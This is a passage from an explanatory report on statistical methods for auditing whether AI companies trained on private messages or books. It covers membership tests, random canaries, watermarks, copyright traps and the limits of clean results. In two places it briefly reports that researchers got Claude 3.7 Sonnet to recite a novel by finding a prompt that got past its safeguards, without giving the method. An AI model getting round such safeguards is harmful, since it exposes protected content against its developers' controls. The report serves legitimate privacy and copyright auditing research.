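The same arithmetic supports a more modest use of these tests. If a leaked document suggested that the company had trained on half of the 10,000 messages, the test would flag 250 of the 5,000 the company used and 50 of the 5,000 it didn't. Now 83% of the flags would be right, even though the test is the same. Rezaei and Liu reject membership inference as sole proof but accept it in an investigation, where it can help the auditor decide what other evidence to look for. Zhang and colleagues also accept it as a filter for a researcher who has generated thousands of possible training texts and wants to choose which to check by hand, since a false flag then wastes only time.

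Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the 2025 decision in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's own admissions, so no one had to infer from the model's behaviour what it had trained on. The researchers expect technical evidence to matter more when a company admits nothing, but they consider membership tests "insufficient, on their own".

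Supporting evidence, such as a leaked document, raises the odds before the test that the model used the data, but it can't fix a test that responds to something other than membership. If the model predicts all messages from 2025 well, a flag on one of them adds no evidence beyond the leaked document.

### Attempts to correct the comparison

Several papers from 2026 try to remove the effect of mismatched texts using the *propensity score*, a statistical tool that medical researchers use to compare patients who chose a treatment with patients who did not. Here, the propensity score π(x) is the probability that a text x is a member, judging only by the text. A blind baseline can estimate it.

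Even and colleagues use this score to give more weight to non-members that look like members. Each non-member gets a weight of π/(1 − π), where π is its score, so a score of 0.8 gives a weight of 4 and a score of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.25. In the experiment with press statements, this weighting lowered the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result with properly matched titles. When they applied it to Pythia-12b, most of the apparent signal disappeared on arXiv papers, computer code and medical articles.

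Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, separate what the text reveals from what the model reveals:

log [P(in | x, model) / P(out | x, model)] = log [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] + log [p(model | x in) / p(model | x out)]

"In" and "out" mean that x was or was not in the training data. The left side measures all the evidence about membership, and the last term measures the part that comes from the model. To isolate that part, the audit randomly discards guesses that were easy to make from the text alone. It keeps every guess about a text with π = 0.5, a quarter of those with π = 0.8, and about one in a hundred with π = 0.99. It then checks whether the remaining guesses are right too often for a model that reveals little about its training data.

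The result is a number μ, which is 0 if the model reveals nothing. Otherwise, telling members from non-members is as hard as telling which of two bell curves a number was drawn from, when both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. For a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text for 150 passes, the uncorrected audit gave a lower bound of 1.86 on μ. The corrected audits gave lower bounds from 0.67 to 0.76, depending on how they estimated π. The correction removed more than half of the apparent leakage but left clear evidence that the model had memorised something.

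Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, consider this approach too cautious when the two groups differ greatly. They instead estimate the scores that well-matched non-members would have received. They fit a statistical model to the available non-members, relating each text's score to its content, and use it to predict scores for texts like the members. This assumes that unused texts with similar content get similar scores in both groups. When the groups barely overlap, the prediction is also a guess about texts unlike any used to fit the statistical model. Yang and colleagues therefore test the method on the non-members, predicting the scores of some from those of others that differ from them, and use the errors to lower their final estimate.

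None of these methods fully answers Zhang and colleagues. They start from texts that the auditor knows were in the training data and measure how much the model reveals about them, whereas Maria wants to know whether her email was there. An auditor could substitute the suspected messages for the known members, but a correction can only remove differences that the propensity score captures. If the model learned Maria's announcement from her blog, the wording of her email would not show it. Cebere and colleagues acknowledge that evidence can refute a propensity model but never prove it correct, and they recommend publishing the propensity model so that others can look for differences it missed.

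Their email example shows how much the result depends on the comparison texts. They considered an audit of the Pythia models that used Enron emails, which were in the training data, as members and emails from a separate collection of spam and ordinary mail as non-members. Classifiers that did not use Pythia could tell the two collections apart with an AUC of about 0.98. Without a correction, the audit would have indicated strong leakage. After the correction, the lower bound on μ was zero, so the audit could not show that Pythia revealed anything about the Enron emails, even though it had trained on them.

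## Which tests of training data have a known false-positive rate?

An auditor who hasn't sent the emails yet can use a random draw to create the comparison instead of searching for comparable texts. If the company doesn't train on the emails, its model can't depend on the outcome of the draw, so chance alone determines how often the test wrongly flags the company.

### Random strings and coin tosses

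Suppose the auditor writes down 1,000 random strings of equal length, picks one at random and puts it in emails to Tom. When the company releases a new model, the auditor measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and finds that the planted one has the lowest. Because the auditor picked the string at random, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss if the company had not trained on the emails, so the p-value is 0.001.

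Zhang and colleagues, who reject ordinary membership tests as proof, accept this one. If the auditor reports use whenever the planted string is among the k best of N, then

false positive rate ≤ k/N

Suppose a model was trained without the emails. However it ranks the N possible strings, only k of them can be in its top k, so the randomly drawn string is one of them with probability k/N. This holds for every model the company might have trained without the emails, so the auditor doesn't need to train any. A model may still rank a few strings highly by chance, but the auditor is unlikely to have drawn one of them.

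The proof requires that every string is equally likely to be chosen and that the choice affects the model only if the company trains on the planted text. Rowling's choice of a hero's name would fail the second condition even if she had picked it at random, because a model could learn the name from what other people wrote about Harry Potter. Nobody has a reason to write about a string of random characters, especially one in a hidden part of a web page that crawlers read but visitors don't see.

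The draw can also be a coin toss. Suppose the auditor writes two versions of each of 20 messages and tosses a coin for each message to choose which version to send. Later, the model has a lower loss on the sent version in 16 of the 20 pairs. Of the 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes of 20 tosses, 6,196 would give a count of 16 or more, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.006. The test is unbiased even if one version reads more naturally than the other, because the coin was equally likely to pick either.

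A company can use the same idea to check its own training. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes a procedure in which the company randomly includes or leaves out each of many canaries, trains one model, and then guesses from the model's scores which canaries were included. One model is enough because each canary is included or left out independently of the others.

### How many copies of a string does a model need?

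A low false-positive rate is of little use if the test never detects anything, and text that appears only once in the training data has little effect on the model. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) studies how often a planted string must be repeated before a test can detect it. The string, called a *data watermark*, is random, and the owner of a collection adds it to every document before release. The owner later compares the model's loss on this string with its loss on many unused strings drawn in the same way.

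In small models trained on 100 million tokens, adding the string to more documents made it easier to detect, with little further gain beyond about 200. Longer strings were also easier to detect, because the average loss over many tokens varies less among unused strings, so the planted string stands out more. More training data made the string harder to detect in a model with 70 million parameters, but made almost no difference in one with 410 million.

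Wei and colleagues tested a much larger model, BLOOM, using strings that were already in its training data. BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters, and its training data is searchable. The data includes StackExchange posts, which often contain *hashes*, random-looking strings that software computes from a file or text. Detection became reliable once a hash appeared about 90 times. Some 128-character hashes gave extremely strong results after as few as 12 appearances, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100. Two long hashes with many copies remained hard to detect because all the copies were in the same document. An auditor would therefore do better to spread a string over many messages than to repeat it within one.

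Wei and colleagues also tested a watermark that readers can't see, which replaces some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. The stronger version randomizes the replacements separately for each word. It worked about as well as a random string of 20 characters, but it became weaker when several owners used it in the same training data, because the data then contained most of the possible spellings.

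Random characters are easy to recognise as a plant. Mapmakers used to catch copyists by adding streets that did not exist, and Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried something similar with *copyright traps*, which are made-up passages repeated throughout a book. They placed traps in 7,500 books and added these to the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They then measured how well their best test could tell planted traps from unused ones:

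| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The model was trained on each copy twice, and only the longest traps with the most copies were reasonably detectable. For these traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for predictable wording to 0.8 for surprising wording, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

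The contrast with BLOOM fits what Wei and colleagues found about scale, since BLOOM has 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and was trained on far less text. BLOOM's hashes were also more random than CroissantLLM's traps. The number of copies an auditor needs therefore depends on the model, and neither study gives that number for today's commercial models.

An AUC of 0.748 means that a planted trap looks more suspicious than an unused one about three times in four, which isn't enough to prove anything about one book. But Meeus and colleagues generated both kinds of trap in the same random way, so an owner with a set of books, each with its own trap, could test whether the planted traps look more suspicious than unused ones more than half the time. With about two dozen books, this test would have roughly 80% power at a 5% false positive rate.

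Many companies delete repeated text before training, which could remove the traps by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly from one another so that they survive this step. According to the paper, current quality filters would probably leave these traps in place, but a company looking for them could remove them.

### Two versions of every message

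An auditor can combine faint traces from many different texts instead of repeating one string. In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) make two versions of each item, publish one at random and keep the other secret. A paraphrasing program writes both versions of a text, while for pictures the method adds a faint pattern to one version and subtracts it from the other. Any membership test can then score the two versions. A poor test lowers the audit's power to detect use of the data but can't raise the false-positive rate.

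The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model, on short texts such as film reviews and news items. In a typical experiment, 1,000 of the 10,000 texts belonged to one owner, who had marked them. After one pass through the data, the audit detected the owner's texts in all 20 trials. It detected nothing in 20 trials on the model from before fine-tuning. One person's mail would be a far smaller share of a general training set than the 10% tested here, and a smaller share can make detection less reliable. In experiments with an image classifier that returned only labels, the audit succeeded in all 20 trials when the marked pictures were 10% of the training data, but in only 8 of 20 when they were 1%.

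An auditor who pays for every query may want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But checking an ordinary p-value after each pair and stopping when it first drops below 5% would produce a false-positive rate far above 5%, because each check is another chance for the p-value to drop that low by luck. Huang and colleagues instead test the pairs in random order and keep updating a range for the final count, which is the number of pairs in which the model would favour the published version if the auditor tested them all. They calculate the ranges so that, with high probability, all of them contain the final count. The auditor stops and reports that the data was used once the bottom of the range reaches a fixed threshold.

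The drawback is a stricter threshold. With 1,000 pairs and a 5% limit on false positives, the published formula requires a final count of at least 562. An auditor who tested every pair and checked only once could report use at 527.

Later work has extended the approach. Huang's dissertation, *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (2026), uses decoy passwords as canaries to detect stolen password databases with a similar guarantee. *RepoMark* (2025) applies the idea to software by creating several versions of a program that do the same thing and ranking the published version among them. STAMP (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) compares a public rewording of each text with several private ones. It detected test collections that had appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it.

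### Tests that need no planting

Most people who suspect a company have not planted anything, but they can still get a known false-positive rate if somebody made a random choice for another reason.

In 2023, Oren and colleagues used question order to check whether models had trained on published AI tests. The auditor measures the model's loss on the questions in their published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the model has never seen the file, the published order should be no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss. If it does have the lowest loss of all 100, the p-value is 0.01. Wei and colleagues point out that the method assumes someone shuffled the questions before release.

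Without the shuffle, the false positive rate is unknown. Emails are usually in date order, and a model may assign a higher probability to a question followed by its answer than to the reverse, even if it was trained on neither. The test can also miss real use if a company splits the file and mixes the pieces with other data before training, because this destroys the order.

*Dataset inference* compares the suspected texts with a second set from the same author that the company can't have seen, so it does not rely on order. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues score every text with many membership tests and use half of each set to learn which combination of scores best separates the suspected texts from the unseen ones. They then use a t-test to check whether this combination also separates the other halves.

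In a test on the Pythia models, the method compared texts from each part of the training data with texts that the developers had held back. With about 1,000 texts, every p-value was below 0.1. Comparisons between two sets of held-back texts all gave p-values above 0.5. But a threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, since it allows false positives in 10% of tests on data the model wasn't trained on.

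Dataset inference assumes that the two sets of texts differ only in whether the company could have used them. This held for Pythia because the developers of its dataset had set texts aside at random, but Zhang and colleagues object that an author's unpublished drafts differ from the published work. In an experiment by Maini and colleagues, a single membership test separated older from newer Wikipedia text with an AUC of 0.7, although Pythia had trained on neither. Dataset inference looks for the combination of scores that best separates the two sets, so the same difference could produce a very small p-value even if the company had used neither set. An author can avoid this by writing 2,000 texts and publishing a random half, but that again requires planning ahead.

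### When a model reproduces the text

Lawsuits against AI companies often rely on a simpler kind of evidence, which is that the model can recite a long passage. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a rank test too, because the real text has come out ahead of every other plausible continuation. If all these continuations were equally likely beforehand,

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

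Suppose Maria's email contains a booking code of six characters, each drawn at random from 26 letters and ten digits. There are about 2.2 billion such codes. If the auditor tries 1,000 prompts and gets one code in reply to each, a model that did not use the email has at most about a one in 2.2 million chance of giving Maria's code.

The exact false-positive rate is unknown when a model reproduces ordinary prose, because nobody can count the plausible continuations and they aren't equally likely. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", or repeating text from the prompt, is not evidence of what a model was trained on. Researchers therefore use short prompts and look for long, unusual passages. For several distinctive sentences, the false-positive rate is practically zero.

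Recent models can reproduce far more than a few sentences. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues gave the open model Llama 3.1 70B short extracts from the first Harry Potter novel. For 42% of the book, the model had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported tests on four commercial models, in which they gave each model the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after the researchers found a prompt that got past its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

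These results prove that the text was in the training data, though not which copy the company used. They also concern one of the most widely copied books in the world, and a model is much less likely to reproduce a private email that appears once in its training data.

### Which documents did the company use?

A test of a whole collection doesn't show which documents in it the company used. In November 2026, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, proposed a method that addresses both questions. It divides each document into passages, combines several membership scores for each, and gives extra weight to the few that look most suspicious, since a model may have memorised only part of a document. It then compares the document's score with the scores of n documents that the company certainly did not use:

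p = (1 + number of unused documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the suspected document is also unused, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 documents, so the p-value is valid.

A list of suspicious documents also needs a correction for the number of tests. Niu and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the average false discovery rate. The auditor chooses a limit q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last one in position r that is no greater than r × q/m. The procedure flags that document and all those before it. With ten documents and a limit of 10%, the start of the list might look like this:

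| Position | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 |

If the other five p-values are also above their limits, the procedure flags four documents. The limits rise because a longer list can contain more errors without increasing their share. If r documents have p-values below r × q/m, we would expect at most about r × q of them to be unused documents, a share of q. The guarantee is an average over many audits, so any one list may contain a larger share of errors.

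The procedure would have prevented the false accusations in the earlier example, where 99 of 104 flags were wrong, but usually by flagging nothing. With 10,000 messages and a 10% limit, the first position requires a p-value of 0.00001 or less. A message can reach that only if the auditor has at least 99,999 unused messages for comparison.

As in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, detecting that a model had used a collection was much easier than identifying which items it had used. Niu and colleagues tested sets of scientific papers on a Pythia model that had trained on half the papers in each set. With 100 papers, a test of the whole set detected this use in essentially every trial, but the method correctly identified fewer than 10% of the papers used. With medical questions and answers used to fine-tune a Llama model, it correctly identified about 75% of the records used. In both experiments,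 on average, fewer than 10% of the items it identified had not been used.

The guarantee holds only if the unused documents are *exchangeable* with the suspected documents that were not in the training data, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities of the scores. In the medical experiment, choosing comparison records with too many long answers pushed the false discovery rate above its 10% limit when only a tenth of the suspected records were in the training data. The method also needs some documents known to be in the training data to learn how to combine its scores. An auditor can at least meet the exchangeability condition by choosing at random which messages to send.

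### A test of a promise about private messages

Suppose a company promises not to train on the email that its AI agent reads for users. The auditor invents 120 families planning camping trips and writes each one a packing list of 50 ordinary items. Software puts each list into two random orders, and a coin toss decides which order the family will use. Both versions contain the same items, so the model can't favour one for its subject or vocabulary. A filter is also less likely to remove ordinary words than random characters or phone numbers.

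The auditor then divides the families by lot into three groups of 40:

- families whose mailboxes are connected to the agent;
- families with the same kind of mailbox but no agent;
- families who have no mailbox and paste their list into chats on accounts where the company openly trains on chats.

Over three months, each family sends its list in 200 messages with different text around it. That is more than the 90 copies needed for BLOOM, though it may not be enough for another model. In the first group, the auditor regularly gives the agent tasks that require it to open the emails, such as finding the date of the trip. The agent's answers must not repeat the list, because the company may be allowed to train on chats.

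The auditor waits for a model trained after the emails were sent, then queries it from a new account with no connected mailbox and web search off, so that the assistant can't look up the list. For each family, the auditor measures the model's loss on both orders and records whether it is lower for the order the family sent.

The auditor reports use if the sent order wins with the agent for at least 28 of the 40 families. Without training on the lists, this would happen 0.8% of the time. If training makes the sent order win 75% of the time, as with the most detectable copyright traps, the power is 82%. If it wins only 60% of the time, the power is about 13%.

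| Agent | No agent | Chats | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 or more | About 20 | Any result | Strong evidence that the company trained on email read by the agent |
| 28 or more | 28 or more | Any result | The email reached the training data, but possibly through the mail service |
| Below 28 | Below 28 | 28 or more | No evidence of use, from a test that can detect lists in chats |
| Below 28 | Below 28 | Below 28 | Inconclusive, since the test may be too weak |

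A result between these cases, such as 29 wins with the agent and 26 without, would show that the company used the email but leave the route uncertain. To conclude that the agent was responsible, the auditor should also compare the two groups directly with a permutation test.

A sceptic could suspect the auditor of deciding afterwards which order was the "sent" one, or of testing many models and reporting one. Before sending the first email, the auditor should therefore record:

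- both orders of every list, the coin tosses and the groups;
- the wording of the promise and the settings of each account;
- which models the auditor will test, and how many;
- how to calculate the scores and break ties;
- the threshold and the verdict for each outcome.

The auditor can publish a hash of this file without revealing the lists. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash to detect even a small change. If the plan covers five models, the chance of at least one false accusation rises to at most about 4%.

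The test works best if the auditor can get the model's probability for every token of a text the auditor supplies. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get these probabilities, and Niu and colleagues note that some services offer an interface for scoring text. Large commercial services have been more restrictive. In 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities only for text that some of its chat models generated, with up to 20 alternatives for each token, and not for its reasoning models. Anthropic's API returned no probabilities. Maini and colleagues suggest that a court or another trusted third party could obtain the model's losses when ordinary users can't.

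The auditor can still run the test on a service that returns only text. They give the model the first ten items of one order, ask for the next item, and repeat this further down the list. They then do the same with the other order and choose the one that gets more correct answers, tossing a coin if there is a tie. This score is much cruder than the loss and will miss more violations, but the false positive rate is still 0.8% because it comes from the coin tosses that decided which lists to send.

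## When does real use escape an outside test?

Suppose that in the packing-list test, the sent order wins for only 21 of the 40 families whose mailboxes are connected to the agent. The auditor then has no evidence that the company trained on the families' email, but the company may still have done so. A clean result rules out more when the auditor sent more messages and when each one was more likely to leave a visible trace.

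### What 300 clean messages rule out

The arithmetic is simplest for a canary, which either produces a hit or doesn't. Suppose an auditor sends 300 messages, each with its own secret link, and nobody opens any of them. If each message has the same probability p of triggering a visible hit, independently of the others, the probability of no hits is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time, so the auditor can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%.

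Doctors use the same calculation for complications that they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the general formula for n patients, known as the *rule of three*:

upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, for n above 30

The rule limits the rate of visible hits, not the rate of use. Suppose a provider's staff read every prompt, against its promise, but open the link in only one prompt in 1,000. An audit with 300 messages would then find nothing 74% of the time, even though the provider had misused all 300. In general,

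p = u × v

where u is the share of messages that the provider uses and v is the share of used messages that lead to a visible hit. If v is 50%, a limit of 1% on p means that the provider uses at most 2% of messages. If v is 1% or less, the provider could be using all of them.

The Dragos study would also have missed a provider that stored or read the prompts but never tried the planted secrets, because storing or reading the prompts would have left no trace on the researchers' servers.

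The rule also assumes that the messages are independent. If all 300 come from ten accounts, and the provider logs everything from some accounts and nothing from others, the sample size is ten. A clean result then rules out only logging that covers more than about 26% of accounts. Timing can matter as much. Canaries sent in May would probably have missed the samples that Together AI collected in June and July.

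When a study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients.

### How training can lose the trace

A single email is a tiny part of a modern training set. The AI company Reflection trained its open model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so a 300-token email would be about one part in 80 billion. A model can also store only a limited amount of detail about individual texts. In the experiments in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), the total amount memorised levelled off near that limit, and each text's share shrank as the dataset grew.

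Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured this dilution. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, choosing at random how often each text appeared, up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger set memorised less of nearly every kind of text. In the larger set, membership tests did little better than chance on texts that appeared once, but were almost perfect on those that appeared 64 times. Beam's training set is nearly 50 times the size of the larger set. But Beam is also a much larger model, which helps the auditor because larger models memorise more.

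Detection also depends on when the texts appear in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them, but inserting them only during the last quarter made it remember more than spreading them over the whole run. An outsider can't see this timing, so they can't distinguish a model that never trained on a message from one that trained on it early and forgot it.

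#### Duplicates

Removing repeated text can undo an auditor's work on a large scale. Reflection cut 245 billion web pages to 97 billion by removing exact duplicates. Removing near-duplicates then cut the English and technical text by about half. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a comparison in which models trained on data that still contained duplicates produced about ten times as much memorised text.

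Whether planted text survives filtering depends on its length and wording. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a standard filter that deletes long passages found in more than one document. It removed about half of the planted passages, which were identical and 100 tokens long. It missed random ten-character strings, which were too short, and a set of differently worded documents about the same invented fact.

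A filter like this could delete most copies of the packing lists, since every copy of a list has the same 50 items in the same order. The auditor could split each list into short blocks with different text between them. The auditor could also use fuzzy traps, which reduce the test's power only slightly. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* reports that replacing four tokens in each copy of a 100-token trap lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87.

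#### Random-looking text

Randomness makes a canary less likely to produce a false positive, but it can also cause data filters to remove the canary. Reflection removes lists of hashes from its code data. *Primus* (2025), a collection of cybersecurity texts, leaves out any text that a simple language model predicts too poorly. *SynthCoder* (2025), a project on code completion, discards the most predictable 5% and the least predictable 5% of its examples. The filters for *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a small model trained on a single graphics processor, kept 31% of 9.65 million records. They rejected records including very short ones and those with a high share of digits.

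If such a filter removes Maria's two-line email, the company has not trained the model on it, so a clean result is correct. But a clean result is misleading if the filter removes the auditor's strange canary and keeps the ordinary emails around it.

Cui and colleagues avoid this problem by planting invented facts in normal prose, for example that a dish called Heritage Pie comes from Argentina. They pick the country at random from a list and later check whether "Argentina" is more predictable to the model than the alternatives. But in a training set of 100 million tokens, a small model gave significant results at every document length only once the set contained at least 256 documents about the pie. The effect weakened as they enlarged the set to a billion tokens.

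#### Delay

An auditor can also test too early. The Olmo 3 models of November 2025 were trained on Dolma 3. According to *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), the arXiv papers in Dolma 3 came from an older collection that ended in April 2023. A canary in a paper from May 2023 would not have reached the models through that collection, even though they came out two and a half years later. Similarly, a company that copies Tom's mail this spring may not train on it until next year. The auditor should therefore keep the secrets and plan from the start to test later models too.

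### Filters on the answers

A model may have learned a message even if its answers never contain it, because many services check a model's output before the user sees it. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for instance, has a setting that hides suggestions matching public code. Models may also refuse to recite text they have learned. In the Harry Potter experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recited the text only after the researchers got past its safeguards.

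These filters affect generated text, so they don't interfere with a test that reads the model's probabilities for text the auditor supplies. If the service returns only text, the auditor can ask the model to choose between two versions of a list instead of reciting one. A filter that blocks long matches won't block a short answer like "the second".

### Messages that the company rewrites first

A company may train on something derived from a message instead of the message itself. Google's promise about Gmail, for example, allows training on summaries and excerpts. Companies also commonly rewrite public data before training on it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how the firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of artificial text for training, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing material from the web.

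Suppose Maria wrote "Big news, there'll be three of us by June!" and a program turned this into "The sender is expecting a baby in June." The company has used her email, but the model was never trained on her exact words and may predict them no better than anyone else's. Ertan and colleagues found that membership tests become weaker when a developer paraphrases text before training. The packing-list test would probably fail too, because a summary such as "a list of camping equipment" loses the order of the items.

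Models can learn facts from reworded text. Wei and colleagues trained versions of their Hubble models on paraphrased biographies and could still extract personal details from the models. When a biography appeared many times in training, the larger model was better at supplying details from a name alone if the copies were varied paraphrases than if they were identical. An auditor who expects text to be reworded should therefore plant facts and ask about them in new words.

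The auditor has less evidence if the company releases only the artificial text and not the model trained on the original messages. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that canaries designed for testing a model work poorly here, because a very strange canary may affect the model without influencing the text it generates. The paper recommends canaries that mostly resemble the surrounding data but contain some surprising wording. Even these fail if the program that rewrites the messages leaves out the planted detail, as it might if it is meant to remove personal information.

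### Uses that barely change the answers

Some uses of data affect the service even though the assistant memorises little of the text. Many companies train a *reward model*, which ranks possible answers, and then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model ranks highly. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) compared this with ordinary fine-tuning. A coding model memorised 17.6% of a set of examples when it was fine-tuned on them directly, but only 0.9% when the examples were used to train the reward model. A company that trained a reward model on private messages would have used every message, but a test for memorised text would miss nearly all of that use.

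A spam filter is even harder to test, because it returns only a decision about each incoming email. If a provider added Maria's announcement to the filter's training data as an example of legitimate mail, the filter might become very slightly more likely to accept other emails about babies. An auditor would need emails so close to the borderline that this change reversed the filter's decision. The auditor also couldn't compare the filter with one trained without Maria's email.

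One person's contribution to a statistic can be impossible to detect from outside. Suppose a provider counts how many users mentioned a pregnancy last month and sells the total to a pram maker. Maria's email raises the count from 41,302 to 41,303. Even if the total were public, an auditor who added a hundred fake accounts would raise it by only about 0.2%, too little to notice. In such cases, as with human review, the auditor needs the company's own records.

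### Accounts that differ from real ones

A test on fake accounts may not show how the system treats real ones. Platforms look for fake accounts to prevent spam and fraud, and may limit the ones they suspect or leave their messages out of training data. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers often hide that their accounts are fake to keep their results realistic. A company that wanted to conceal a broken promise could also try to recognise an audit and behave differently during it.

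A fake account can be unrepresentative even if nobody suspects it. It is usually new, with few contacts and no purchases, and an ad system may need months of history before it targets anyone. A company may also apply a practice only in some countries, on some subscription plans or to a small trial group. If the company trains on the email of one user in twenty, an audit with 40 connected mailboxes will include two of those users on average, and none 13% of the time. Two affected families would be very unlikely to raise the number of wins to the 28 that the packing-list test requires.

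Morosini and colleagues list the difficulty of building representative samples among the known problems of black-box audits. Some auditors recruit real users, whose accounts have a normal history. These auditors have less control over what each account does, but they can still randomly choose which volunteers receive the planted email.

### Planning the test and reporting a clean result

Before sending anything, the auditor should choose the smallest effect worth detecting and work out how many accounts or messages the test needs. With canaries, if one message in 1,000 triggers a hit, the auditor needs about 3,000 messages for a 95% chance of at least one hit, by the rule of three.

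For the packing lists, suppose the auditor wants to detect training on the email of 40% of connected accounts. Suppose also that the sent order wins 75% of the time in those accounts, as before, and 50% of the time in the rest. The overall win rate is then

0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%

With a false positive rate of 1% and a power of 80%, the number of families needed is roughly

N ≈ [(2.326 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 248

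The values 2.326 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for 1% and 80%. The auditor could round up to 250 families and report use if the sent order wins for at least 144 of them. The original test had 40 families in each group because it assumed that the company trained on everyone's email. With three groups of 250 families and 200 messages per family, the auditor must send 150,000 messages, and accounts on that scale are more likely to attract the company's attention. If that is too many, the auditor can test only for larger effects, but should say so in the plan.

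The report of a clean result should state what the test could have found. Medical researchers do this for complications that never occurred. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* uses the rule of three to give upper limits for such complications, and adds that the limits "do not establish that the true event rate equals zero". If the sent order wins for 131 of the 250 families with the agent, and the lists pasted into chats pass the threshold, the auditor could write:

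> We found no evidence that the three models we tested had trained on email read by the agent. The same test detected training on chats. If email affects the models as strongly as we assumed, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting training on email from 40% of accounts like ours. It could easily have missed training on fewer accounts or on summaries, and it did not cover later models or human review.

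The same result would not justify the headline "Company does not train on private email".

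## What can inspection from inside settle that queries cannot?

No outside test can justify the claim that a company does not train on private email. But in January 2025, LinkedIn used internal evidence to persuade lawyers who were suing it that a similar claim was true, within nine days.

### The LinkedIn lawsuit

Alessandro De La Torre, a paying LinkedIn customer, sued the company on 21 January 2025. He alleged in *De La Torre v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2025) that LinkedIn had disclosed Premium customers' private "InMail" messages to other companies to train generative AI models. LinkedIn's contract with these customers allowed it to process their personal data only to provide, support and improve its own services.

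De La Torre's lawyers had no AI output containing a private message, so they relied on changes to LinkedIn's settings and policies. In August 2024 the company added a setting, on by default, that let it and its affiliates train generative models on users' data. On 18 September, the day news outlets reported on the setting, LinkedIn added AI training to its privacy policy. A linked help page mentioned that "another provider" might train the models. The lawyers also argued that many rival networks had ruled out training on private messages, while LinkedIn had never publicly denied doing so.

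These facts justified suspicion, but they would have been much the same if LinkedIn had trained only on public posts, because it would still have needed the setting and the new policy. The complaint alleged the use of De La Torre's messages "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand.

De La Torre dropped the case on 30 January. His lawyer, Eli Wade-Scott, said LinkedIn "has shown us evidence that it did not use their private messages" for AI training, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). A LinkedIn vice president wrote, "We never did that." ITPro's *LinkedIn lawsuit over AI model training withdrawn* states that De La Torre accepted this. But the notice of dismissal gives no reason, according to *LinkedIn Exposed Premium Members' InMail Messages to Train AI Models* (2025), and leaves him free to sue again.

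Neither side's statement described the evidence. It might have been a list of each model's data sources, with records showing that no training program had read the message database. The lawyers' word carries some weight, because they had a financial interest in continuing. Still, nobody else can check what they saw, whereas anyone can repeat an outside experiment.

### What each kind of access can establish

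| Access | What it can establish | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | Whether a message is in the files | Rewritten messages, and files the company holds back |
| Reading data-pipeline logs | Which programs read which data, and when | Copies made outside the logged systems |
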